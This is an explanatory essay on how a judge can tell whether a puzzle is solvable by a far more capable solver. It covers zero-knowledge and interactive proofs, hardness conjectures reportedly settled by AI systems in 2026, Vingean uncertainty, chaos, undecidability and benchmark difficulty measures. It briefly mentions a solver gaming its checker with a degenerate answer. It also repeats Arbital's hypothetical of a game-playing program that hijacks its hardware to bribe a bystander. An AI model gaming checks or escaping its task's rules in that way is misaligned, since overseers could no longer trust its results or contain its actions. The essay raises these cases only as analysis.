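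Building a puzzle from a known answer doesn't make the answer hard to find. Suppose a setter multiplies 83 by 97 to get 8,051. A solver who notices that this is 49 less than 8,100 can write it as 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), and get the factors without a search. The same method works on the product of two primes with hundreds of digits if the primes are close enough together. Solvers can also use large amounts of computing power. Newsroom America reports that an Anthropic engineer used Claude to help factor a 270-digit number in September 2026, by coordinating computing capacity rather than by finding a new algorithm.

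Another way to plant an answer is to apply a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse, and publish only the output. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson did this on 29 November 2026 with the title of an unreleased Anthropic paper, as the blogger thezvi recounts in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. Hoskinson posted a *hash*, a short scrambled code computed from the title. Somebody recovered the title by 7:10 the next morning. Hoskinson hadn't mixed in any random characters, so anyone could hash a guess and compare the codes. Guessers could also limit themselves to plausible titles for a mathematics paper, which are far fewer than all possible strings of characters.

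Bodwin and Grossman use a planted solution to show that a player with limited computing power can have a winning strategy and still be likely to lose. In their game, player 1 publishes a circuit, and player 2 wins by naming an input for which it outputs 1. If player 2 fails, player 1 can try to name one, and if both fail, player 2 wins. Player 2 always has a winning strategy, because if such an input exists, player 2 can name it, and if none exists, both players fail. But player 1 can choose a secret input, run it through a function that is hard to reverse, and publish a circuit that outputs 1 only for inputs with the same result. Player 2 will then probably not find such an input in time, and player 1 wins by revealing the secret. A much more capable player 2 might still find one, and player 1 can't rule that out just by knowing the answer.

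### Proof from someone who holds the solution

When a setter plants a solution in a puzzle, other people have to trust that it exists unless the setter shows it to them, which would spoil the puzzle. In 1986 Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found that the setter can instead give a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces a judge that a solution exists and reveals nothing else about it.

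The standard example is colouring a *graph*, which is a set of points with lines, or edges, between some of them. The puzzle is to colour each point red, green or blue so that no edge joins two points of the same colour. A prover who has such a colouring goes through the following steps with the judge:

1. The prover shuffles the three colours at random. All the red points might become blue, for instance, all the blue ones green and all the green ones red. There are six ways to do this, and each gives another valid colouring.
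2. The prover writes the new colour of each point on a card, seals it in an envelope, and lays out the envelopes so that the judge can see which belongs to which point.
3. The judge picks one edge at random.
4. The prover opens the two envelopes at its ends, and the judge checks that they hold two different colours out of the three.
5. They destroy the envelopes and start again with a fresh shuffle.

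If the graph has no valid colouring, at least one edge must fail the check however the prover fills the envelopes. With 100 edges, the judge has at least a 1% chance of picking an edge that fails, so a cheating prover survives a round with probability at most 0.99. The probability of surviving 100 rounds is at most 0.37, and for 1,000 rounds it is at most about 0.00004. A graph with 1,000 edges would take ten times as many rounds for similar confidence.

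An honest prover reveals nothing, because the judge sees only two different colours chosen at random, which the judge could have produced alone. The shuffle is essential because without it the judge could pick a different edge each time and copy down the whole colouring.

The method works for any puzzle with a fast verifier. Because three-colouring is NP-complete, we can quickly translate any such puzzle into a graph that has a valid colouring exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and anyone who has the solution can translate it into a valid colouring. So a setter could prove to a suspicious superintelligence that a puzzle is solvable before it starts work, and a superintelligence could prove to a human judge that it has solved one without revealing the answer.

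When the two parties communicate by computer, they need a digital envelope. The prover can hash each colour together with a long random string and later reveal both. The random string stops the judge from identifying the colour by hashing each of the three in turn. But the hash is shorter than its input, so some inputs must share a hash. A prover able to find a red input and a blue input with the same hash could open the envelope as either colour. A judge facing a much more capable prover should therefore use a scheme in which such pairs almost never exist. Cryptographers have such schemes, which leave even a prover with unlimited computing power almost no chance of cheating. However, a sufficiently powerful judge could work out the colours without the prover revealing them.

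Such a proof shows that the puzzle has a solution, but not that anyone could find it starting from the puzzle. The prover could have coloured the points first and then drawn edges only between points of different colours. The judge would learn more if the prover coloured a graph that somebody else had drawn.

Games need a different protocol, since a claim like "this opening wins at Chomp" has no short solution to put in envelopes. The judge can't test the claim by playing against the prover either, because a strong player will often beat a weak one from a losing position. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that a judge who can toss coins and has only polynomial time can check any claim in PSPACE by questioning a more powerful prover. The judge need not trust the prover. Such claims include who wins a game, provided that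 the number of moves is at most polynomial in the size of the board.

The protocol turns the game into arithmetic. A position has the value 1 if Ann wins it and 0 if she loses. If it is Ben's turn and his two options have the values a and b, Ann needs to win after both, so the value of the position is ab. If it is Ann's turn, she needs only one of them, so the value is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). These formulas still work when the judge replaces the zeros and ones that describe the moves with other numbers. At each step the prover sends a polynomial that describes how the value depends on one choice. The judge checks that it agrees with what the prover has already claimed, substitutes a random number, and asks the prover to defend the result. A prover who started with a false claim has to send a false polynomial at some step, and two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points.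 The judge's random number is almost certainly not one of those points, so the prover is left with another false claim to defend. After the last step the judge can do the remaining calculation alone. If the polynomials have degree 10 or less, there are 1,000 steps, and the judge draws from 10^18 numbers, a cheat succeeds with probability at most 10^−14.

A prover can use the same method to convince a judge that a puzzle has no solution, which isn't possible with the envelopes. But the general protocol requires the prover to compute values that depend on the whole tree of possible games, so a superintelligence that had found the winning opening through insight might lack the resources to prove it this way.

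### Which hardness assumptions still stand

Strategy-stealing, the pigeonhole and parity arguments and Shamir's protocol are all proved without relying on any conjecture, but most claims that a solution is hard to find depend on one. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled several of the conjectures that complexity theorists had been using to support such claims, and not always in the expected direction.

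The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the most prominent to be disproved. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of making every condition in a list true at once, where each condition joins at most three true-or-false statements with "or". Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that the worst-case solving time grows exponentially with the number of variables for any algorithm. Hundreds of papers relied on this to argue that no algorithm could solve some other problem faster than a stated time. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published a faster algorithm, which also counts the solutions, and Anthropic published a separate disproof within hours. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi*, both companies' models found their results on 16 October. The version of OpenAI's proof verified by the proof-checking program Lean has a slightly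 weaker time bound, but according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, it still refutes the hypothesis. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is a stronger claim, was refuted as well.

A judge who cited the hypothesis in September to show that a superintelligence would need exponential time for 3-SAT would have been wrong by the end of October. The new algorithms don't run in polynomial time and have no practical use so far. But one of the first to doubt the hypothesis was a human expert, Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions* reports that he had long been sceptical and felt vindicated, while Paturi was surprised.

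The Unique Games Conjecture had the opposite outcome. It concerns networks in which each link has a rule specifying which colour at one end goes with each colour at the other. It is easy to tell whether a colouring can obey every rule, because a solver can try each colour at one point and follow the links. The conjecture is that it is NP-hard (at least as hard as everything in NP) to distinguish networks in which some colouring obeys nearly all the rules from those in which every colouring breaks nearly all of them. OpenAI released its model's proof on 6 October, as thezvi describes in *New Math from OpenAI*. Researchers had already shown that, if the conjecture is true, it is NP-hard to beat the best known methods for many puzzles that ask for a good answer but not necessarily the best one. Those results now depend only on the assumption that P ≠ NP.

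That assumption remains unproved. P = NP would mean that every puzzle with a fast verifier also has a polynomial-time method for solving it. Eurasia Review still described the question as open on 3 December 2026. A related question in algebra has been answered, however. The *determinant* of a two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d is ad − bc, and its *permanent* is ad + bc. The determinant remains easy to calculate for larger tables, but on 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic each proved that the number of arithmetic operations needed for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, this doesn't imply P ≠ NP, though the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said that a proof of P ≠ NP now felt, for the first time, as if it might not be far off.

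| Claim about difficulty | What it assumes | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No polynomial-time method finds the winning move in every minimum poset game or every symmetric Maker-Maker game | P ≠ PSPACE, which would follow from P ≠ NP | Unproved |
| Some guaranteed, easily checked solutions take more than polynomial time to find | A statement stronger than P ≠ NP | Unproved |
| Two large secret primes are hard to recover | No fast factoring algorithm for ordinary computers | Unproved |
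| A judge can't see into the digital envelopes | Some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, which implies P ≠ NP | Unproved |
| Slightly better approximations are out of reach for many puzzles | Unique Games Conjecture and P ≠ NP | Conjecture proved, P ≠ NP unproved |
| 3-SAT takes exponential time | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Disproved |

The assumption that factoring is hard is the one that matters most outside mathematics. Peter Shor's algorithm would factor large numbers in polynomial time on a quantum computer, but nobody has built one powerful enough. In late November 2026 a rumour spread that an AI company had found a fast method for ordinary computers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* reports that the papers Anthropic released on 30 November did not concern RSA. One of them gave a quantum attack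 on newer encryption standards, and Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reported that it posed no immediate danger. Two days later the US National Security Agency urged operators of sensitive networks to replace their encryption faster. According to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, an official told reporters that the warning concerned a different discovery, which AI companies had disclosed to the government privately. The agency and two other government bodies said that recent advances were not an "immediate and widespread threat". They did not describe the discovery, so a judge who consults only published work may already be underestimating what the companies' models can solve.

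## Predicting success without predicting the method, and where this fails

A judge who has no proof that a puzzle is solvable can still reason from what they know about the solver. In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes visiting a distant city and being driven to the airport by a friend who lives there. The visitor can't predict which way the friend will turn at any junction, but is confident enough of arriving to rely on the ride to catch a flight. The prediction would be the same if the friend lived across town and every turn were different. It depends only on believing that the friend wants to reach the airport, plans well enough and knows the roads.

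If this reasoning carried over to a superintelligence, a judge could call a puzzle solvable without having any idea how to solve it.

### Deep Blue and Vinge's principle

The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could make those moves yourself and play at least as well as it did. So programmers who build a machine that plays better than they do can't predict its exact moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an article on a website about AI alignment, generalizes this: in a domain too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The principle is named after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer. When he tried to write about a character of superhuman intelligence, his editor told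 him that neither he nor anyone else could do it.

As people become surer that a chess program is strong, they become less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win. Arbital calls this combination *Vingean uncertainty*.

Deep Blue's programmers could predict that it would beat them at chess, but not how. Horgan interviewed them for *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* three weeks after the machine lost a match to Kasparov in February 1996. One of them, Joseph Hoane, said that any cheap commercial program could thrash him, so he could safely have predicted a loss to Deep Blue. Murray Campbell, the team's best chess player, found its moves hard to explain even afterwards, because they came from a search of some 20 billion positions and the machine printed only its main line of play.

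Deep Blue's programmers were much less sure of the result against Kasparov. In Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue*, Campbell recalled that before the 1997 match he had thought a draw was the most likely outcome, and that he still expected one going into the last game. The programmers knew Deep Blue's goal, since they had built it to win, but they didn't know whether it was better than Kasparov.

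The philosopher Daniel Dennett observed in *Intentional Systems* (1971) that the best chess computers had already become too complex for even their designers to predict by following the program, let alone by tracing the electricity through the circuits. An opponent's best hope was to work out the most rational move and assume the computer would make it. Dennett added that this also fails if the opponent is worse than the computer at finding the best move. Such an opponent cannot predict the moves but may still be able to predict the winner.

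Vinge's principle doesn't imply that every move is unpredictable. Yudkowsky, who plays about two games of chess a year, can guess that Kasparov won't leave himself open to checkmate on the next move. The principle also holds only when the predictor has limited time. Given enough time, as a reader of the Arbital article objected, anyone could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its program with pencil and paper. The 1997 machine examined at least 100 million positions per second, so a person who examined one per second would need more than three years to reproduce one second of its search.

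### The same forecast for a champion and a random player

A player who rolls dice to choose moves is unpredictable too, so unpredictability alone is no reason to expect a player to win. In *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky shows this with a thought experiment. For any chess position, he writes down how likely he thinks Kasparov is to make each legal move, and a computer then picks a move at random with those probabilities. His forecast for this random player is identical to his forecast for Kasparov at every turn, yet he expects to beat the random player easily and lose to Kasparov.

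For example, suppose Yudkowsky assigns a total probability of 2% in each position to moves that look to him like blunders, and Kasparov does make such moves 2% of the time. Over 40 moves, the random player has a 55% chance of making at least one. It chooses them at random, so they are usually as bad as they look. Kasparov makes them just as often, but he does so when they work, such as when giving up his queen forces a win. His opponent should therefore worry when he makes an improbable move, though the same opponent could welcome one from the random player.

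The two forecasts of the result can differ only because Yudkowsky can't calculate where each move leads. The rules of chess determine whether a queen sacrifice wins, and someone with unlimited computing power would know the answer whoever made the move. The logics of know-how assume that every agent knows every theorem, so they can't represent Vingean uncertainty.

A commenter on a repost of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that a coin also fits the description. Nobody can predict a single toss, but in 10,000 tosses the number of heads will fall between 4,900 and 5,100 about 95% of the time. But that forecast follows by arithmetic from the forecast for each toss, whereas Kasparov's win doesn't follow from the forecasts of his moves, because the random player has the same forecasts and loses. Coin tosses also don't correct for interference. If somebody turns 500 of the tails over to heads,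 later tosses won't make up for it, whereas the driver who finds a road closed takes another one and still reaches the airport.

### Testing the inference premise by premise

Applied to a puzzle, the argument from ability to success has four premises:

1. The solver is pursuing the goal.
2. The solver is more competent in this domain than anyone or anything known.
3. The domain leaves room for better play than anyone has shown so far.
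4. Some course of action open to the solver leads from the present position to the goal.

A judge has the best evidence about the solver's goal if they built the solver. Deep Blue's programmers, for example, chose the features it used to score positions. For a solver whose goals nobody can inspect, the evidence is mostly its past behaviour. Even a solver that is trying to pass may be pursuing something slightly different from what the judge intends. A real chess player can win by bribing the opponent, and a solver whose only goal is to satisfy the checker is willing to submit a magic square of nine fives if the checker accepts it.

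Competence is easier to measure in chess than almost anywhere else, because players have ratings that can be used to predict results. Under the usual formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 91% in a match. In 1990 Campbell and three colleagues published a graph that showed their computer reaching a rating of 3,200 by 1992, 400 points above Kasparov's. In 1996 it played at roughly Kasparov's level and lost a match to him 4–2. Campbell told Horgan that the graph only showed what would happen if current trends continued, and that many readers had misinterpreted it. So even with an agreed scale, the people who knew the machine best couldn't reliably predict how good it would be.

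A surprising move is poor evidence of competence. According to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, a fault in the first game of the 1997 match prevented Deep Blue from selecting a move it had analysed, so it made a random one. Kasparov took this for deep strategy. Boyd, of the University of Houston, cites the writer Nate Silver's view that Kasparov thought such an odd move must be a sign of superior intelligence. Kasparov won that game but none of the other five, and nobody knows how much the move contributed to those later results.

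Suppose Kasparov had thought there was a 95% chance that the machine was working properly, and that a working machine would make an inexplicable move 1% of the time, while a faulty machine would make one 50% of the time. After seeing one such move, he should have put the probability of a fault at 72%. Yudkowsky writes that the more a superior player surprises him, the surer he is of losing, but this holds only if he already has good reason to think the player is superior.

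Puzzles also differ from chess in that a chess player only has to be better than the opponent to win, while a puzzle has no opponent. A solver may be better at factoring numbers than every human and every existing computer and still be unable to factor a particular 2,000-digit number by Friday. The judge therefore can't conclude that a solver is good enough for a puzzle just because it is better than everyone else.

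The premise that there is room for better play fails in simple games. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of tic-tac-toe, where even a perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategies. A superintelligence therefore can't solve a puzzle that requires beating such a human. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, point out that a task can leave little room to outperform humans either because it is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly or because it is so hard that no agent could do it well.

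The last premise, that the goal is within reach, can fail even in a game with plenty of room for skill. In chess, a player with a king and rook can force checkmate against a lone king within 16 moves, however well the opponent plays, except in a few positions where the lone king can take the rook at once or has no legal move. If the puzzle is to avoid checkmate from any other position, a superintelligence playing the lone king needs its opponent to make a mistake. If the puzzle is to win, even mistakes won't help, because a king can't give checkmate by itself.

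A weak player can be sure of all this because computers have searched every position with so few pieces. But if someone can search a whole domain, the judge can look up whether the goal is reachable. The argument from ability would be most useful in domains that nobody can search completely.

### Domains too rich to judge

Some AI safety researchers call a domain *rich* relative to a judge if it has too many possibilities, too irregularly arranged, for the judge to search for the best strategies, and if the judge can't easily prove from the domain's known rules that an outcome is unachievable.

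Noughts and crosses meets neither condition. Chomp on a bar 100 squares high and 90 wide meets only the first, because it has far too many positions to search, but the strategy-stealing argument proves that the second player can't beat a perfect opponent. Most tasks in the physical world meet both, because a solver's actions can have effects that the judge never considered. Arbital gives the example of a program that plays noughts and crosses on a real computer. If it could make the transistors work as a radio, get onto the internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent, it would have options that the rules of the game don't mention. Similarly, an agent with three tries at the safe with a million combinations has a 3 in a million chance of opening it if all it can do is dial. If it also has a drill, or the owner's telephone number, that calculation no longer applies.

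Arbital calls an agent *cognitively uncontainable* when a judge can't anticipate the strategies the agent might use. Even a program that is worse than people overall may surprise them in this way by searching where people find it hard to look. In the strong form, the agent uses facts that the judge doesn't know, so the judge wouldn't recognise the winning plan even after seeing it. Arbital's example is a person in the 11th century who wants a cooler house. They could understand a plan to run river water over the nearby surfaces, but couldn't tell from a sketch of an air conditioner that it would work.

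Now suppose this person has to judge two puzzles. One is to build a machine that keeps a house cooler than the river all summer, and the other is to build a sealed box that cools the room it stands in forever, with no fuel and nowhere for the heat to go. Engineers can now build the first machine, but the second is physically impossible. Someone who knows neither how an air conditioner works nor the laws of thermodynamics can't tell which puzzle is which, so their verdict on both should be "I can't rule it out".

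The main difficulty with judging puzzles in a rich domain is that a judge who knows too little to prove a goal impossible usually also knows too little to prove it possible. The solver's extreme capability doesn't help, because ability is only useful if there is a way to succeed. Researchers developed the idea of a rich domain to think about containing dangerous AI systems, where being unable to rule something out is a good reason for caution, but it isn't enough to certify that a puzzle has a solution.

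To do better, the judge needs separate evidence that the goal is reachable. This evidence may come from a nonconstructive proof, a planted solution, or nature. Birds, for example, showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone could build an aeroplane.

### Chaos

A judge can sometimes prove that a physical task is impossible without anticipating the solver's ideas, because the solver would need information that it can't get. The clearest cases are chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. Suppose a solver knows the position of a ball to one part in a billion, and the error doubles at each collision. After 30 collisions the error has grown by a factor of 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, and the prediction is worthless. A measurement a thousand times more precise extends the prediction by only 10 collisions, because 2¹⁰ is about a thousand.

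*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) calculates the limit for an idealised pinball table, where a ball moves without friction among three round discs. Each disc has radius R = 2 cm, and the gap between discs is L = 5 cm. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing between the discs for as long as possible.

Suppose the player's estimate of the ball's path is off by a small distance, e. The ball then hits the disc at a point where the surface is angled differently from what the player expected, by at least e/R. Reflection doubles that angle, so when the ball reaches the next disc, the estimate is off by at least 2Le/R, which is five times the original error. If the error starts at the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, then after 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5¹², to about 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disc, so the player can't tell whether the ball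 will hit the next disc or miss it.

Heninger argues that no intelligence could predict the ball for longer, because quantum mechanics makes its speed less certain the more precisely its starting position is known. Even before that limit, better instruments help very little. By the same arithmetic, predictions from a camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre fail at the fourth bounce. Making the camera a million times more accurate, down to the width of an atom, adds only eight bounces.

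The solver is ignorant here in the same way Maisy is about her safe, so thinking harder won't help. Weather is a more familiar case. Heninger and Johnson write that after about 10 days, simulations of the atmosphere do worse than a guess based on the local climate. The climate remains predictable, and AI Impacts, the research organisation that published Heninger's essay, notes that we can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system even when its exact path is unpredictable.

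Several readers of Heninger and Johnson replied that an agent needn't predict a system it can steer. Heninger's own account of professional pinball supports them. Good players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that returns it to the flippers, which keeps it away from the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic. Steering can also work inside the chaotic region. If a player could nudge the ball after every bounce and correct its path to within a tenth of a millimetre, the error would grow to about half a millimetre by the next disc, where the player would correct it again. The ball could stay in play indefinitely, although without corrections its path becomes unpredictable after 12 bounces, even with atomic precision.

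*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* gives a real example. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, can swing chaotically, but a rapid vibration will hold it upright. The essay also objects that if chaos prevented effective planning, it would prevent humans from planning too. To show that a superintelligence couldn't do much better than people, someone would have to show that people have already found most of the regularities in the world.

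Steering works only while the agent stays in contact with the system, and one commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay pointed out that other agents can cancel small interventions if they react quickly enough. The objections succeed against the broad claim that chaos keeps a superintelligence close to human level, but they don't affect the pinball calculation. Heninger and Johnson themselves accept that many tasks leave ample room to outperform humans.

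A judge's verdict depends heavily on how the setter words the puzzle. If the task is "Say which disc the ball will hit on its 20th bounce", any solver that can only watch has to guess, with about one chance in three at best. If the task is "Keep the ball between the discs for 20 bounces", it may be easy for a solver that is allowed to touch the ball.

### Task classes that no algorithm covers

Chaos limits solvers that lack information. In some other task classes, the solver has all the information it needs and every instance has a definite answer, but no algorithm gets every instance right.

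One such class is polynomial equations to be solved in whole numbers, positive or negative. The puzzle is to find a solution or correctly report that there is none. Checking a proposed solution takes only arithmetic. The equation x³ + y³ + z³ = 32 has no solution, because a cube leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 8 when divided by 9, and three such remainders can't add up to a number that leaves 5, as 32 does. This argument doesn't rule out a solution for 42, but Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found the first one only in 2019, and its three numbers have 17 digits each. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers.

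The proof translates computer programs into equations, so that an equation has a solution exactly when the matching program eventually stops. It therefore depends on Alan Turing's 1936 theorem that no program can always determine whether other programs will stop. To see why Turing's theorem holds, suppose there is a program, H, that takes any program and its input and always correctly determines whether that program will stop or run forever.

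1. Write another program, D, which reads the text of a program and asks H whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input.
2. If H answers "it stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H answers "it runs for ever", D stops.
3. Give D its own text. If H says that D stops, D runs for ever. If H says that D runs for ever, D stops. H is wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist.

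D is built to make H in particular fail, and decision theorists disagree about whether problems of that sort are fair. When D runs on its own text, it either stops or doesn't, so some other program gives the right answer, even if all it does is print that answer. But no single program gets every instance right, and computer scientists call such a class of instances *undecidable*.

This theorem applies to a superintelligence that runs as a computer program, as it does to any other program. The superintelligence might still get vastly more instances right than people can, and the theorem doesn't identify which ones it would get wrong. A judge therefore can't use undecidability to conclude that a particular equation is beyond it. The equation for 42, for example, was unsolved in 2018 but has since been solved.

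A single puzzle that asks for a proof can be impossible for a related reason. Take any fixed list of axioms from which only true statements follow. If the axioms were enough to prove, for every program that runs for ever, that it does, then H could exist. It would run the program while searching through all possible proofs, until either the program stopped or a proof turned up that it never would. Since H can't exist, at least one program runs for ever although the axioms don't prove it. The puzzle "Prove from these axioms that this program never stops" then has no solution, even though the statement is true and the verifier is perfectly reliable. A judge may be unable to distinguish such a puzzle from one whose proof is merely very long.

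Undecidability disappears if the setter limits both the length of answers and the verifier's running time, because an exhaustive search is then certain to end. The remaining question is whether the agent has enough resources to solve the task.

### The case against a universal problem solver

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that a popular definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), as a system that can solve any problem, is either mathematically impossible or conceptually empty. If "any problem" is unrestricted, it includes Turing's problem of predicting which programs stop, which is undecidable, so no algorithm can guarantee success. If the problems are restricted until success is possible, "universal problem solver" only means a system that is competent in a chosen domain.

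The claim of impossibility is correct if solving a class means giving the right answer to every instance, including those with no solution. But "solve" can also mean finding a solution whenever one exists. As McCarthy observed in 1956, a search through all possible answers does this for any puzzle with a verifier that always finishes. Such a universal solver is easy to write but useless, because it might take longer than the age of the universe and it never reports that a puzzle is impossible.

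The claim that a program wins every winnable chess position with seven or fewer pieces is informative even though it covers a restricted domain, so "conceptually empty" is too strong for the other case. All claims about ability need some such restriction. The earlier definition of what an agent can solve specified information, resources and a required probability of success. Majumdar's own definition of AGI similarly specifies a task class, a probability distribution over the tasks, a scoring method and a resource budget, and one of its conditions is that the agent reaches a given score on a large enough share of tasks drawn from the distribution. The argument does give a good reason to ask which class of tasks people mean when they say that a superintelligence can solve "anything".

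Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can make such a statement false, but the proof shows this only for an agent that is already on the borderline. If an agent has to pass 95% of the tasks and currently passes all of them, the statement becomes false only if tasks that it fails replace more than 5% of the mix.

Majumdar also applies Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem that no algorithm can always tell from a program's code whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Majumdar infers that no procedure can always tell from an agent's code whether the agent is generally intelligent, even if the agent itself carries out the procedure. Like Turing's theorem, this would rule out a method that works for all agents, but not a proof about one of them. For example, one can prove that a program that tries all 362,880 arrangements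 of the digits 1 to 9 will solve the three-by-three magic square.

The inference also has a flaw, because Rice's theorem is about programs that may run forever, whereas Majumdar's agents have a fixed budget. If the class contains finitely many tasks, a judge with enough time can run the agent on every one. If there are too many tasks for that, the judge can test a random sample. An agent that fails 6% of the tasks has only about a 0.2% chance of solving all 100 tasks in a random sample. But sampling requires a class to draw from and a way to check the answers, and an unsolved puzzle may not come from any class in which the judge can test the solver.

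## Defining difficulty for a solver beyond human range

A judge who can't test the solver on a puzzle may still want to say how hard the puzzle is, for example to set a time limit. One way to define difficulty is to compare solvers by counting how many fail or timing the ones who succeed. Another is to calculate how much computation it takes to find and check a solution. Test designers mostly compare solvers, which works well as long as some succeed and others fail.

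### Difficulty as other solvers' failures

The simplest measure of difficulty is the share of solvers who fail. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), for example, ranks questions by how likely a competent human expert is to answer them correctly on the first attempt. But a failure rate depends on who took the test. A puzzle that 60% of beginners fail may be easier than one that 40% of professionals fail. For this reason, *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) replaces the average failure rates of AI models with *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates solvers' abilities and puzzles' difficulties together.

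Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, gives a common version of the formula. The probability that a solver of ability θ succeeds at a puzzle, or *item*, is

p(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the item's difficulty, c is the chance of getting it right by guessing, and the slope, a, determines how sharply success rises with ability. For a multiple-choice question with four options, c would be 0.25. If guessing is hopeless, c is 0, and a solver whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time. Only the gap between θ and b affects the result, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary, and an item of difficulty 4 isn't twice as hard as one of difficulty 2.

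Suppose two items have difficulties of 2 and 4, a slope of 1 and no guessing. A solver of ability 3 succeeds at the easier one 73% of the time and at the harder one 27% of the time, so a short test will show which is harder. A solver of ability 10 fails about once in 3,000 attempts at the easier kind and once in 400 at the harder kind. If it takes a test with 100 items of each kind, there is a 75% chance that it makes no mistakes, in which case its results don't show which kind is harder. Test designers meet this problem whenever models improve. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) counts an item as saturated once the three most capable models of the previous half-year all get it right.

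The method also fails at the other end of the scale, where no solver succeeds on an item. The formula fits the results better as b increases, so the data give no finite estimate of b. An impossible puzzle, such as the magic square whose lines must sum to 16, produces the same data as a possible one that is too hard for everyone tested.

A judge also cannot safely assume that the order of difficulty will stay the same for a stronger solver. Suppose item A has difficulty 0 and slope 1, while item B has difficulty 1 and slope 3. A solver of ability 0 gets A right 50% of the time and B only 5%. A solver of ability 3 gets A right 95% of the time and B 99.8%. The curves cross at ability 1.5, and above that solvers are more likely to get B right, even though its difficulty is higher. Something like this happens if A is a long calculation in which anyone can make a mistake, and B needs one idea that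 a strong solver always has.

### Hours of human work

Human working time looks like a firmer scale because a judge can measure it before any AI system attempts the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, introduced the *time horizon*, the length of task, in human time, that a model completes with a given probability. To calculate it, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). This is much like item response theory, with human time in place of the difficulty parameter b.

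If no human can do the task, there is no human completion time to measure. Measurement becomes impractical well before that point, because few experts will spend weeks on a test. By January 2026, METR's collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and METR (2026) reported that it had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest.

Even measured human times can understate a task's difficulty if they exclude failed attempts. Suppose ten experts attempt a task, two finish in five hours, and eight give up after ten. The average time of those who succeeded is five hours, which makes the task look easier than it was. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, explains that METR used averages of this kind, treated them as exact, and relied on rules of thumb where no human had succeeded. Taking failed attempts into account raised the models'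 horizons by 28% to 47%. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizon's doubling time was much less sensitive, changing by less than 10% in every variation. Human times may therefore be accurate enough to show a trend but too rough to set a time limit for a particular puzzle.

Faulty tasks also distort the scale. If 2% of the tasks are broken, even a solver that can do all the others can score at most 98%. METR (2026) pointed out in January that its method would then give every model a 99% time horizon of zero. It added that very long horizons are hard to interpret. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI system can replace someone on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone.

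METR was still using human time in late 2026, but was increasingly estimating it instead of measuring it. In the spring, according to Understanding AI, the confidence interval for the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks available and METR had too few failures to set an upper limit. Before its November update, METR warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. The full title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added more open-ended tasks and others that METR estimates would take humans far longer than the original ones.

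In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI also grades research tasks by the estimated hours they would take a human. Its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The lower success on longer tasks is consistent with using human hours to measure difficulty. But success varied at least as much by kind of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

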